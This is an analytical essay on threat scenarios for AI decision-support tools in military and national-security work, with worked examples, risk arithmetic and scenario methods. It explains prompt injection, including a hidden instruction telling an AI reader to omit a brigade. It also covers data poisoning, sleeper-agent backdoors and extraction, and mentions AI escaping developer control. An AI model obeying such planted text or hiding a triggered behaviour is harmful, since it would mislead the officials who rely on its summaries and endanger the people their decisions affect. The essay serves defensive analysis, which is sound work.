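# Threat scenarios for the misuse and exploitation of AI decision-support tools in national security

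## What decision-support tools do and what can go wrong with them

In national security, a decision-support tool is software that gathers, summarises or ranks information, or recommends a course of action, and leaves the formal decision to a person. Intelligence analysts use these tools to search intercepted messages, targeting staff use them to rank potential targets, planners use them to compare ways of running an operation, and crisis advisers use them to estimate what the other side will do next. A threat scenario is a short, concrete account of how one of these tools could lead to harm. It covers who acts, what access they have, what the tool produces, what a person then decides and what follows. Researchers and officials write scenarios to expose weaknesses, without claiming that the events will happen. A scenario is more useful the more closely it matches real tools and real ways of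 failing.

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviews tools advertised mostly by American firms and sorts their tasks into awareness (mapping forces, spotting odd ship movements), planning and execution (choosing targets, matching weapons to them, drafting courses of action) and prediction (giving early warning of war, estimating the odds that a plan succeeds). It leaves out software that steers a missile or a drone swarm. Products often cover more than one of these categories. Some early demonstrations showed a single chat assistant that could identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft plans and send commands to a remotely piloted vehicle.

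Prediction worries them most. Weather obeys well-understood physics and forecasters have measured it for a very long time, yet forecasts hold for only a week or so. Human decisions are harder to predict. Someone who flips a fair coin many times can become very sure that heads comes up half the time, but still can't predict the next toss. A commander who asks where the enemy will move is partly asking for a prediction of a single event like that.

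### From a photograph to a decision

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the think tank IAPS, describes a hypothetical targeting case that includes a satellite photograph of concealed vehicles.

The tool labels the shapes in the photograph as a military formation. It combines this with intercepted calls between enemy commanders and social media posts in which nearby civilians mention unusual military traffic. It then adds an entry to a ranked target list, with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of the harm a strike would do to civilian infrastructure. A targeting analyst selects the entry and asks for strike options, and the tool pairs available aircraft or other platforms with munitions. When new intelligence indicates that the vehicles are about to leave, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already on station. The revised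 option uses a munition with a larger blast radius, so the estimate of civilian harm rises. The commander who authorises the strike, another officer and a military lawyer weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians.

These three people may never have looked at the photograph. They see a rank, a percentage and an estimate, each of which depends on earlier steps. If the first label was wrong, perhaps because the vehicles were farm lorries, the mistake affects every later step unless somebody goes back to the image.

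Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that the tool has framed the decision before any human is involved. They add that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, does not cover tools that only advise because it presumes, wrongly in their view, that advice leaves human judgement intact. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations gave a calmer account to the Euronews journalist Desmarais in *AI on the battlefield*. He said that people cannot analyse every piece of incoming intelligence, so the software does the mundane sifting and humans interpret the result and act. Both accounts fit the same workflow, but they differ on whether the person at the end has the time and information to reject the tool's output, which only measurement can settle.

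### Tools in use and the strategy behind them

The best-documented American tool is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) described it as a tactical platform that fuses sensor data to detect objects in real time. That description now looks narrow. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, and *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October 2026.

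Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The growth came with Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Many teams work at once, so each target may have had more than four minutes of review, and the figure doesn't show how many of the targets Maven itself proposed. Still, any promise of careful human review has to hold at a pace like this.

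GenAI.mil, by contrast, is a portal that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial chatbots, at first mainly for back-office work. It opened in December 2025 and by September 2026 offered Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Mazol said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and that about half a million did so nearly every day, as Harper reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published the same week, gives another official figure, which is inconsistent with Mazol's if both count the same thing. By either figure, more than half the workforce has tried it. Mazol also said that the department would put frontier models, the most capable ones available, on its secret and top-secret networks, where staff could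 easily use an office chatbot for intelligence work.

Another commercial model, Anthropic's Claude, reportedly ran inside Maven. Desmarais cites press reports that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and in preparing an operation against Iran's supreme leader. After Anthropic refused to remove its guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon cancelled the contract and signed with OpenAI.

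Evidence from other countries is thinner. Probasco and colleagues list Anticipe, a planning aid from the French firm Thales. For China, they list a "Real-time Combat Intelligence Guidance System" from the company StarSee and an army request for software to model battalion and company command decisions. Verdi and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Desmarais that no public information shows that China has integrated AI into its military. The army's request and StarSee's sales brochure are consistent with that statement, since neither proves that a unit uses the software.

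The American expansion follows a written policy, the Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy of 9 January 2026. In that memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, Secretary Pete Hegseth set the aim of an "AI-first" fighting force and ordered seven projects to lead the way:

- Swarm Forge, to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI;
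- Agent Network, to build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) for battle management and decision support;
- Ender's Foundry, for simulation;
- Open Arsenal, to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours;
- Project Grant, on deterrence;
- GenAI.mil;
- Enterprise Agents, for office work.

Agent Network is the most directly relevant to decision support. It covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

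Several of the memo's orders change what can go wrong. New models should reach users within 30 days of public release. The AI office may direct the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and anyone who refuses its data requests has seven days to justify the refusal. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive requirements that do not come from statute. Hegseth's stated reason is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what a model does and what its operators intend.

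There is a good case for replacing models quickly, because rivals will not wait and a newer model may well make fewer mistakes than the one it replaces. But Probasco and colleagues want commanders to know which tasks a tool has passed tests for, and under what conditions, so each new model has to be tested again. Thirty days is not long to do that for a portal with well over a million users.

### Threat, vulnerability and risk

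InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, has collected the standard meanings of "threat", "vulnerability" and "risk" in US government computer security. A threat is any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through its information systems, for instance by unauthorised access or by altering data. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that a threat could exploit. InterPARES Trust's *NIST Risk Management Framework 2010* gives the 2010 definition of risk, which combines how likely a harmful event is with how bad its effects would be.

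Decision-support tools broaden what counts as a threat and what counts as a weakness. Where the threat is a person or a state, a useful description covers intent, ability and access. The weaknesses include the people around the software, because an analyst with forty reports to clear by noon can be exploited just as a bug in the code can.

A ministry might use a tool to condense foreign news into a morning brief. The threat in this example is a foreign intelligence service that wants the ministry to believe a neighbour is mobilising, can write convincing news copy, and owns a small news site in the tool's feed. The vulnerability is that the tool merges reports without showing when a claim comes from only one outlet. The vulnerability exists even if no foreign service has noticed it, and the foreign service would still be hostile if the ministry fixed the tool.

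Suppose the planted story has a one-in-twenty chance each year of reaching the minister unmarked, and would then trigger a needless border deployment costing 10 million dollars. A crude estimate of the risk is 500,000 dollars a year. Dropping the news site from the feed would make the story less likely to reach the minister, and requiring a second source before any deployment would make a false story less likely to cause harm. If the ministry used the same tool only for sports news, the weakness would be just as severe, but the risk would be close to zero.

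The numbers, including the one in twenty, are made up, as they usually are. A well-built scenario can show how a threat would exploit a vulnerability and what might follow, but not how likely that is.

### Misuse, exploitation and unprovoked failure

The same false sentence could reach the minister in other ways. An official who favours the deployment might rephrase the request until the tool produces an alarming summary, and pass that one on. This is misuse, in which someone with authorised access uses the tool for a forbidden or harmful purpose. The foreign service's planted story is exploitation, in which an adversary manipulates the tool, its data or its users. Or the tool might confuse two towns with the same name. This is an unprovoked failure, which nobody intended. Judging by the account in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), the near-boarding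 of a Chinese ship in 2026, after a chatbot misidentified its cargo, was also an unprovoked failure.

The minister cannot tell misuse, exploitation and unprovoked failure apart by reading the brief, but their remedies have little in common. Against misuse, an organisation needs limits on access, logs that somebody reads, and penalties. Against exploitation, it needs to vet data sources, stage attacks on its own tool, and tightly limit what the tool may do in response to outside text. Unprovoked failure calls for tests under the conditions of actual use and for users who routinely check the original document. A ministry that treats every false brief as enemy action will secure its data feeds but won't stop the tool from mixing up the two towns.

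Misuse gets the least attention of the three in this literature. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list adversarial compromise, misalignment, cognitive bias and loss of skill, but not deliberate harm by an authorised user. Misuse is also the hardest to define, because it depends on who sets the rules. Hegseth's memo requires AI contracts to allow "any lawful use" and calls for models free of vendor policies that might limit lawful military applications. Under the memo, a use that broke Anthropic's terms would count as misuse only if it also broke the law or the department's own rules.

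### How the tools fail, and what is new about it

*Evasion* means altering an input so that a classifier gets it wrong. In January 2024, NIST, the US standards institute, gave the example of markings on a stop sign that lead a driverless car to treat it as a speed limit sign. Military examples might include false sensor readings or a pattern painted on a vehicle's roof. Armies have long used camouflage and dummy tanks for the same purpose, but this kind of pattern has to fool only the software. A human looking at the same picture might see an ordinary truck with odd paint.

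*Data poisoning* means planting false or manipulated material in the data that a model learns from or consults. (NIST uses "poisoning" only for the training stage and classes planted web pages and documents as "abuse".) An analyst who discovers a forged report can remove it from the file, but a model that has learned from the forgery holds no separate copy to remove, and NIST warns that making a model unlearn specific examples can be difficult. Alina Oprea, a co-author of the NIST study, said that controlling a few dozen training samples could be enough to poison a model. In a variant that Rosen and Anderson-Samways call a sleeper agent, the altered model behaves normally in testing and misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears.

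*Extraction* means recovering secrets from a model through its answers. An outsider can ask a chatbot many innocent-looking questions and piece together its weak points or the sources it learned from. Spies have long assembled secrets from harmless fragments, but models make access harder to control. A filing system can check a reader's clearance for each document, but a model trained on those documents has no such check built in. Probasco and colleagues note that Scale AI markets its Donovan chatbot as one that customers can adapt with classified data. Anyone allowed to query such a model may be able to extract material that they could not have opened as a file.

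Of these problems, *prompt injection* is the closest to being new. It is text, hidden in a document or message, that a language model treats as an instruction. Suppose an enemy expects American forces to capture a laptop and adds a line in white type to one of its files, telling any AI reader to leave a certain brigade out of the summary. A human translator would find the line and report it. A language model receives its instructions and the document as one stream of text, and may comply. Older software had a similar flaw, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms, but programmers learned to keep commands and data strictly apart. Nobody has an equally clean way to separate them for language models. The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), covers both direct injection, typed by the user, and indirect injection, through a document. According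 to the OECD, it also covers supply-chain attacks, misuse and the security of agents. Prompt injection is more dangerous in agents, which can act on the hidden instruction, than in summarisers, which can only write a bad summary. Later sections report how often such attacks succeed in tests.

*Invented output* can occur without an adversary, because a language model produces likely continuations of text, and a likely sentence can be false. Intelligence services guard against informants who make things up for money by checking their motives and track records. A chatbot has no motive to check, and its false sentences are as fluent as its true ones. Errors can also occur without an adversary when a tool is used in a new setting. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that learned to recognise flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston and would not necessarily work in Germany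 or Russia, where the landscape looks different.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, is a human weakness that long predates language models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect it to be worst when a tool combines several analytical steps into one recommendation and the user is in a hurry, conditions that fit the target list above fairly well. Conversation may make it worse. Probasco and colleagues worry that a tool that answers in plain language may lead its operator to treat it as a companion and rely on it for tasks that nobody has tested. A later section covers experiments that have measured the effect.

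In practice these problems combine. A poisoned source does damage because a hurried reader trusts the tool's summary, and the same reader would have passed on a fact the tool made up. This is one reason to write scenarios that continue through to a human decision, whereas a list of attacks would cover only the software.

### Why secrecy favours scenarios

Outsiders can see very little of how these tools work in practice. Probasco and colleagues say they don't know exactly how the systems they discuss work. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Desmarais that with AI, unlike a particular munition, "you don't really see what is being used". Part of the January 2026 strategy is in a classified annex. The models planned for secret and top-secret networks will also make their mistakes there, out of public view.

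It has become harder to find out even who is responsible for these tools. In autumn 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office and redesigned the website, which now names only two officials. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that spokespersons would not confirm who runs the Maven programme. People inside the government may not know everything about how the tools are used either. According to the Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards.

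A scenario avoids much of this difficulty. A writer needs no clearance to invent a tool, a ministry and an incident, and a serving officer can discuss the invented case with an engineer and a member of parliament without revealing a real one. But readers without clearance cannot directly check whether the invented tool resembles the one in service, or whether the safeguard that fails in the scenario has a real equivalent.

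## How a threat scenario is built, with a worked example

NIST's computer security glossary describes the events in a *threat scenario* as "partially ordered in time", meaning that some must come before others and the rest can happen in any order. For example, a forger must publish a document before a tool can retrieve it, but can study the tool's users at any point. The glossary's *threat source* entry includes situations that trigger a weakness by accident, so an unprovoked failure can also qualify as a threat source.

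For a decision-support tool, the scenario also has to continue to a human decision. Some writers publish their scenarios as short fiction, but a page of notes is enough if it covers the right things.

In this fictional example, a national security council uses a language model to summarise reports. The tool searches an archive of embassy cables, reports from allied services and foreign news, picks the documents that best match a question, and writes a two-page summary with references. An analyst edits and signs the summary, a reviewer checks it, and the national security adviser takes it to the council. This week's question is whether a neighbouring government is arming a militia near the border. If the council concludes that the neighbour is arming the militia, it will close the border and send troops there.

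### The steps

The first step is to state what needs protecting. "Accurate intelligence" is too vague, because nobody could judge whether a summary had passed or failed. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes how to test AI systems by attacking them, and calls for an objective specific enough to test. In one of its examples, an assistant that sorts security alerts must not close or downgrade a serious alert until a human analyst has confirmed the change. The council might adopt two rules of this kind. Any claim that could justify moving troops must have two unconnected sources or a label saying it has only one, and every summary must include the best evidence against its conclusion.

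The next step is to specify who threatens that objective, their intent and ability, and then their access. The easiest way to make a scenario unrealistic is to give the attacker too much access. Allahbakhsh and colleagues accept a malicious web page as a reasonable attack on a tool that reads the web, but they would not accept an attacker who alters the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unless that attacker has already broken into the place that stores them. The same test applies to the council, because a foreign service that can already rewrite the archive at will has little need to fool the summariser. A scenario that grants it such access is about the archive's security.

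The path runs through data, model and surrounding software. In this case, a document enters the archive through a collection feed, the search software ranks it, the model turns part of it into a sentence, and the interface shows that sentence with or without its source. Following the claim along this path is better than studying the model alone. Allahbakhsh and colleagues point out that later controls can neutralise a flawed output, while a slight distortion can become serious only after ranking or human interpretation.

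A person then makes a decision. A useful scenario names that person and states what information they have, how long they have to decide, and what they would have done without the tool. The last item is easy to forget, but if the council had already decided to close the border, a false report about the militia changed nothing. The scenario should be just as concrete about the consequence. In this example, the crossing closes, two brigades move out, and a neighbour sends in its own troops in response.

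Controls come last, and each should break a particular link. Allahbakhsh and colleagues sort them by where they act. Access rights and software patches protect the computers. Checks on a document's origin limit outside influence. Restrictions on what the model may do limit its behaviour, and independent verification protects the objective. If a council is worried about forged documents, patching its servers will not make the forgeries less convincing.

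Allahbakhsh and colleagues count a bad output as a successful attack only if an adversary with stated access caused it and it defeated a stated objective. They would treat an ordinary model error as a quality-control problem. That makes sense for a security tester, who has to show that an attack is possible, but someone writing scenarios for the council also has to cover failures that no adversary caused.

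### Three published procedures

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) ask whether the US government could cope with a sudden danger from AI. They name a threat, describe a plausible situation in which it arises, work out how officials could detect it, work out how they could prevent it or respond, and look for gaps. They apply these five steps to an AI system that escapes its developer's control, a foreign actor's theft of a powerful model, and a public release that helps people make biological weapons. Their standard is "*plausibility*, not *certainty*".

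Wasil and colleagues find gaps in detection, escalation and response. The escalation gap is the one most worth borrowing. They imagine a government staffer who receives a worrying report about an AI system and doesn't know whom to tell, or tells a senior official who lacks the background to see why it matters. The same could happen in the council's offices if somebody noticed an odd freight record, so the scenario should establish whom they would ring and whether anyone could withdraw a summary that the adviser had already read. Wasil and colleagues say much less about how a bad output leads to a bad decision. The closest they come to decision support is a paragraph on AI that automates intelligence work, which is about keeping the system secure and under government control.

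Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and two research institutions started from the opposite end, with the person who is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, treat that person as a target. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a diagram of the people, the software and the data that passes between them, mark where one party has more authority than another, and list the entry points, the exit points and the assets to protect.
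2. Look for threats with STRIDE, a checklist that two Microsoft engineers published in 1999. It covers spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (forbidden acts that the records cannot pin on anyone), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege.
3. Choose countermeasures.
4. Check that nothing important is missing. Ditz and colleagues do this only implicitly, in their discussion.

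The list of assets is the original part. Besides passwords and data, it includes four conditions for effective oversight, which come from earlier work by Sterz and others. Overseers must understand the system well enough, be able to intervene, control their own actions, and want to do the job properly. Bribery undermines their desire to do the job properly, and coercion undermines their control over their actions. In the worked example, an eye clinic uses AI to read retinal scans, and a patient could wear contact lenses designed to mislead the model. The doctor is both the tool's user and its overseer, like the council's analyst.

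STRIDE, however, lists things that attackers do, so it has no natural place for an analyst who has not been bribed or threatened and simply believes the summary.

*PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026), by the security consultant Adam Shostack, is a checklist of eight problems to look for in the parts of a system that contain a language model: prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization (treating the model as a person), non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. Over-reliance means accepting the model's results because doing so is cheaper or quicker, or because it lets someone avoid responsibility. Non-explainability matters here too, because an analyst who asks the model why it reached a conclusion will get a plausible story that may have nothing to do with how the model produced the answer.

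Shostack calls over-reliance a threat, while the Isle of Man's government cyber security centre, in *artificial intelligence overreliance*, calls it a vulnerability, which fits the usual definitions better. But Shostack's label is useful in practice, because designers can easily leave users' habits to the training department, whereas a team that lists over-reliance as a threat has to address it in the design. Shostack (2026), in *The Pentagon, China, AI and PHANTOM-B*, uses the near-boarding of the Chinese ship to suggest two ways of doing so. The analyst could confirm on a checklist that they had checked the key facts, and a commander could ask which parts of the report came from AI. Both are sensible, but Shostack chose them after learning what had gone wrong, and a hurried analyst can tick a box without checking anything.

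Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026) describes the four questions behind the firm's approach to security: what a team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good job. PHANTOM-B's eight prompts help only with the second. Shostack deliberately leaves out controls because they change faster than the threats. For the council, the three procedures fit together fairly well. The German diagram lays out the people and the data, Shostack's prompts cover the model in the middle of it, and the questions from Wasil and colleagues cover who would notice and who would act.

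### An official who wants a particular answer

The deputy national security adviser, who is authorised to use the tool, is sure the neighbour is arming the militia and wants the council to act before winter.

The deputy asks it to summarise the evidence that the neighbour is arming the militia, rather than asking whether the neighbour is doing so. The Isle of Man centre warns that language models can be "gullible and influenced by leading prompts". Even so, the first draft is heavily hedged. The deputy narrows the dates to a month with many border incidents, leaves out an embassy whose reports are usually sceptical, and tries again. The sixth draft has the tone the deputy wants, and the deputy sends it to the analyst to sign. Every sentence in it has a genuine source, but it omits the contrary evidence, and the deputy does not include the five earlier drafts.

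Repeating the request makes the deputy much more likely to get the wanted draft. If each request had a 30% chance of producing it (an invented figure), and the attempts were independent, six requests would produce it at least once 88% of the time. The deputy stops at the first success, and the council sees only that draft.

The analyst now has to decide whether to sign. In Ditz and colleagues' terms, the analyst understands the problem and has the power to refuse, but works for the deputy and would like to keep the job. Their diagram includes a "superior" who sends instructions to the overseer and receives reports, but their summary of threats lists the superior only as someone an impostor might pose as. In this branch, the superior is genuine and sends the instruction through the proper channel. The analyst's usual route for a complaint probably also runs through the deputy, which is the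 kind of escalation gap Wasil and colleagues describe.

PHANTOM-B helps less with this branch, because its prompts mostly concern the model and how far people trust it, and the deputy doesn't trust the model at all. Over-reliance is still relevant, but only because the deputy can say that the tool wrote the assessment if the border closure goes badly.

The most useful control is probably to store every question and draft with the final version and give the reviewer the whole set. Someone with no stake in the policy could also word the question, or a second analyst could summarise the same archive without seeing the deputy's version. Ditz and colleagues recommend secure whistleblowing channels as a safeguard against coercion, and in this scenario the channel would have to bypass the deputy.

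Officials pressured human analysts long before language models existed. The tool mainly changes this by letting an official get a rewritten assessment without anyone else knowing. A team of analysts asked to rewrite the same assessment six times would notice and might complain, whereas the tool produces a sixth draft in seconds. But software can log every request, while a spoken request to an analyst leaves no record, so a council that keeps and reads its logs might find this kind of pressure easier to detect than it was before.

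### A planted document

In the other branch, a foreign intelligence service wants the two neighbours to quarrel. It can forge convincing official papers but has no access to the council's network. Instead, it publishes a false freight record in a place the archive collects from. The record shows an arms delivery to the militia.

The forgery contains no hidden instruction, so a filter that looks for prompt injection would miss it. No one has tampered with the model's training either. Shostack's prompt on training issues cites research in which about 250 documents were enough to poison a model during training, but here one document could be enough, because the tool consults the archive each time it answers. The case doesn't fit neatly under any of the eight headings. Shostack expects this and asks readers to use the headings as prompts, not categories.

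Four things have to happen before the false claim reaches the adviser. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the step before it has happened:

- the tool retrieves the document: 0.2;
- the summary repeats its claim as fact: 0.5;
- the analyst accepts the claim: 0.4;
- the reviewer misses it: 0.25.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use the standard rule for a path on which every step must succeed, which is to multiply:

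$$0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.01$$

On average, out of 100 such forgeries, the tool would retrieve 20 and repeat 10 as fact. The analyst would accept four of those 10, and the reviewer would miss one of the four.

A service that can forge one document can forge more. If it makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63%.

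Now suppose that the reviewer is busy and, instead of looking for a second source, asks the same tool whether the archive supports the claim about the arms delivery. The tool finds the same freight record and answers yes. If a reviewer who works this way misses the false claim 80% of the time, the chance of success per attempt rises to 0.032, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts rises to about 96%.

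| Arrangement (all figures invented) | Chance per attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0.040 | 98% |
| Reviewer asks the same tool | 0.032 | 96% |
| Reviewer looks for an independent source | 0.010 | 63% |
| The same, and source vetting halves the chance of retrieval | 0.005 | 39% |

The reviewer who checks sources other than the tool stops three-quarters of the false claims that the analyst lets through. The reviewer who asks the same tool stops a fifth, which is only slightly better than having no reviewer, even though both would have the same place on an organisation chart.

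### Checks that fail together

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this problem. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the rates at which two checkers accept false claims, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors, which is zero if there is no link between them. The chance that both accept the same false claim is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

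If one checker misses 10% of false claims and another misses 5%, and their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both. If the first checker also misses every claim the second one misses, 5% get past both, ten times as many, although neither checker has become less accurate.

The council's analyst and reviewer have error rates of 0.4 and 0.25. If their errors are uncorrelated, both fail on 10% of the false claims that the summary states as fact. With a correlation of 0.3, both fail on about 16%, which raises the chance of success per forgery from 0.010 to 0.016 and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts to about 81%. Both cannot be wrong more often than the reviewer alone is wrong, so while the reviewer's overall error rate stays at 0.25, the chance per forgery cannot exceed 0.025. When the reviewer asks the same tool, the chance rises to 0.032, so sharing the tool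 must increase the reviewer's overall error rate as well as align the reviewer's mistakes with the analyst's.

The evidence that buying a second model from another company helps is mixed. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models from a set of 15 by training simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. Individual accuracy mattered more than family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. If so, pairs of better models may give less protection than their individual scores suggest.

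Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found more benefit. Of 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts, two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material caught 42.7%, while one such review plus one by another developer's model caught 56.7%. But two reviews by that other model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from its being a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. The raw output of the original model's reviews is also missing, and only transcribed findings survive.

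Adding many models doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences related to each other. Because the models tended to get the same items wrong, their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent voters of the same accuracy. A council that reads "all nine systems concur" would therefore be far too confident in the systems' judgment.

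All of these experiments concern models that judge the same material. In the planted-document case that material is false. A second model with nothing in common with the first would still find the freight record in the archive, and so would a human reviewer who opened the original, because the original is forged. It helps to get evidence from somewhere else, such as the shipping company, satellite images of the port, or an embassy that can send someone to look. The two-source rule protects the council only if the reviewer also checks that the second source did not get the story from the first.

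### Comparing controls without forecasting

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI build models of this kind for cyberattacks. They multiply how often someone starts an attack by the chance that it succeeds and by the harm that follows. They suggest using the results to decide, among other things, which step most deserves a defence.

Comparisons of this kind can hold even when an estimate behind them is far off. Suppose the true chance of retrieval is 0.02, not 0.2. The chance of a success in 100 attempts then falls from 63% to about 10% with the careful reviewer, and from 96% to about 27% with the reviewer who asks the same tool. The original forecasts would be badly wrong, but the reviewer who asks the same tool would still let through 3.2 times as many forgeries per attempt as the careful one, because that ratio depends only on their miss rates, 0.8 and 0.25.

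The council should therefore put its effort into estimating those two numbers. Experimenters have measured how often people accept AI advice in other settings, but the council could run its own test by putting known forgeries into a copy of the archive and counting how many each kind of reviewer catches. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend recording the number of trials, the success rate, the model version and what the tool retrieved. If the reviewer who used the tool missed only 30% of the forgeries, the case for changing the procedure would be much weaker.

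The figure for 100 attempts is less reliable than the figure for one, because it assumes that each forgery succeeds or fails independently. In practice, one change to the collection feed might block them all, or one trick might keep working until somebody noticed it. If all 100 succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one success would be 1% instead of 63%. The probability of success will also change over time, because an adversary service whose forged freight records fail will try something else.

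The number of steps also affects the estimate. Ten steps with a 70% chance each have a combined probability below 3%, so an author can make almost any danger look unlikely by dividing the scenario into enough steps. Murray and colleagues divide a path until an expert can estimate each step, and they leave out steps that the attack does not strictly need. They warn that finer division misses some routes that an expert would have allowed for in a broader estimate. For simplicity, their equations also give no weight to routes that nobody has modelled. In the council's case, for example, a journalist might quote the freight record and the adviser might read the article, without the tool being involved.

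To limit false precision, they ask experts for a range as well as a best guess, then run many simulations across those ranges. They also did a small test of their expert review by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person, in a field with many recorded attacks to compare against. There is no comparable public record of forged documents in a security council's archive.

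Murray and colleagues also expect their method to understate the total when a few rare cases cause most of the damage, and they advise modelling such cases separately. The border crisis could well be one of them, because the consequences of a false claim reaching the adviser could range from an awkward phone call to a war. The 0.01 is only the chance that the claim reaches the adviser.

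## Scenarios written for publication

Researchers and campaigners publish most of their scenarios without probabilities. They want readers to notice a danger, and often to support a remedy, so they write about people with names and jobs. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors, is an early model. It surveys threats to digital, physical and political security and illustrates them with short stories, which it says are not forecasts. In one story, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a finance ministry and explodes when it recognises the minister. Another, closer to decision support, is about a man who is angry about corruption. He posts long rants online and buys smoke bombs for a speech in a park, and the police come to his workplace because software that predicts civil disorder has flagged him.

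Brundage and colleagues wanted policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and researchers to think about how others might misuse their work. But the story about the angry man stops when the officer arrives, so readers don't learn what evidence the officer had seen or whether an officer could overrule the software. Later authors have mostly tried to supply these details.

### Mistakes in a targeting chain

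*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* is an illustrated web story that Airwars, a group that studies civilian harm in war, published with the AI Now Institute in July 2026. It follows a fictional operation through six stages: sensors and data, surveillance, intelligence and identification, selection, strike, and assessment afterwards. According to Antipov (2026), in *Человек в контуре — только на бумаге*, a Russian news report on the project, the story is fictional because real systems are secret and outsiders cannot reconstruct how a particular army uses them. Using an invented army also made it possible to show general principles without making unproven accusations against a real one.

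In the story, an army's software scans satellite images of an enemy town and flags twelve unusual sites in a month. At one of them, a disused community centre, unmarked trucks come and go, so the army tracks every phone that enters. A new phone appears, and its owner sends a text. A program's translation of the text includes the words "launching soon", which trigger an emergency protocol. The analyst on shift can see the original message but doesn't speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable.

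Telecoms records link the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. A scoring program gives him seven out of ten, the lowest score that counts as membership of the opposing army. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, which includes machine-translated social media posts, six calls to members of that army in two weeks, and three trips near one of its bases. About 20% of Christo's Instagram followers and 30% of his Facebook connections also belong to that army. The analyst skips the rest and confirms the score. Commanders send a drone, whose software detects people loading crates onto trucks and classifies them as men of military age from their size and gait. The analyst urgently recommends a strike before the trucks leave.

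Nobody in this story handles raw evidence for long. The items in Christo's file are also less independent than they look. A man whose brother serves in the opposing army might well have soldiers among his online contacts, phone some of them and travel near the base, so his file would list three grounds for suspicion that all result from his brother's service.

Airwars warns that scoring models often class civilians as combatants, but gives no rate. As an invented example, suppose the town has 20,000 adults, 400 of whom belong to the opposing army, and the program flags 80% of the members and 5% of everyone else. It will flag 320 members and 980 civilians, so about three-quarters of the people it flags are civilians. An analyst who expects the software to be right most of the time will confirm far too many of its flags. Christo has also entered a watched building and sent an alarming text,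 which makes him more suspicious than the average flagged resident, but only if the translation is correct.

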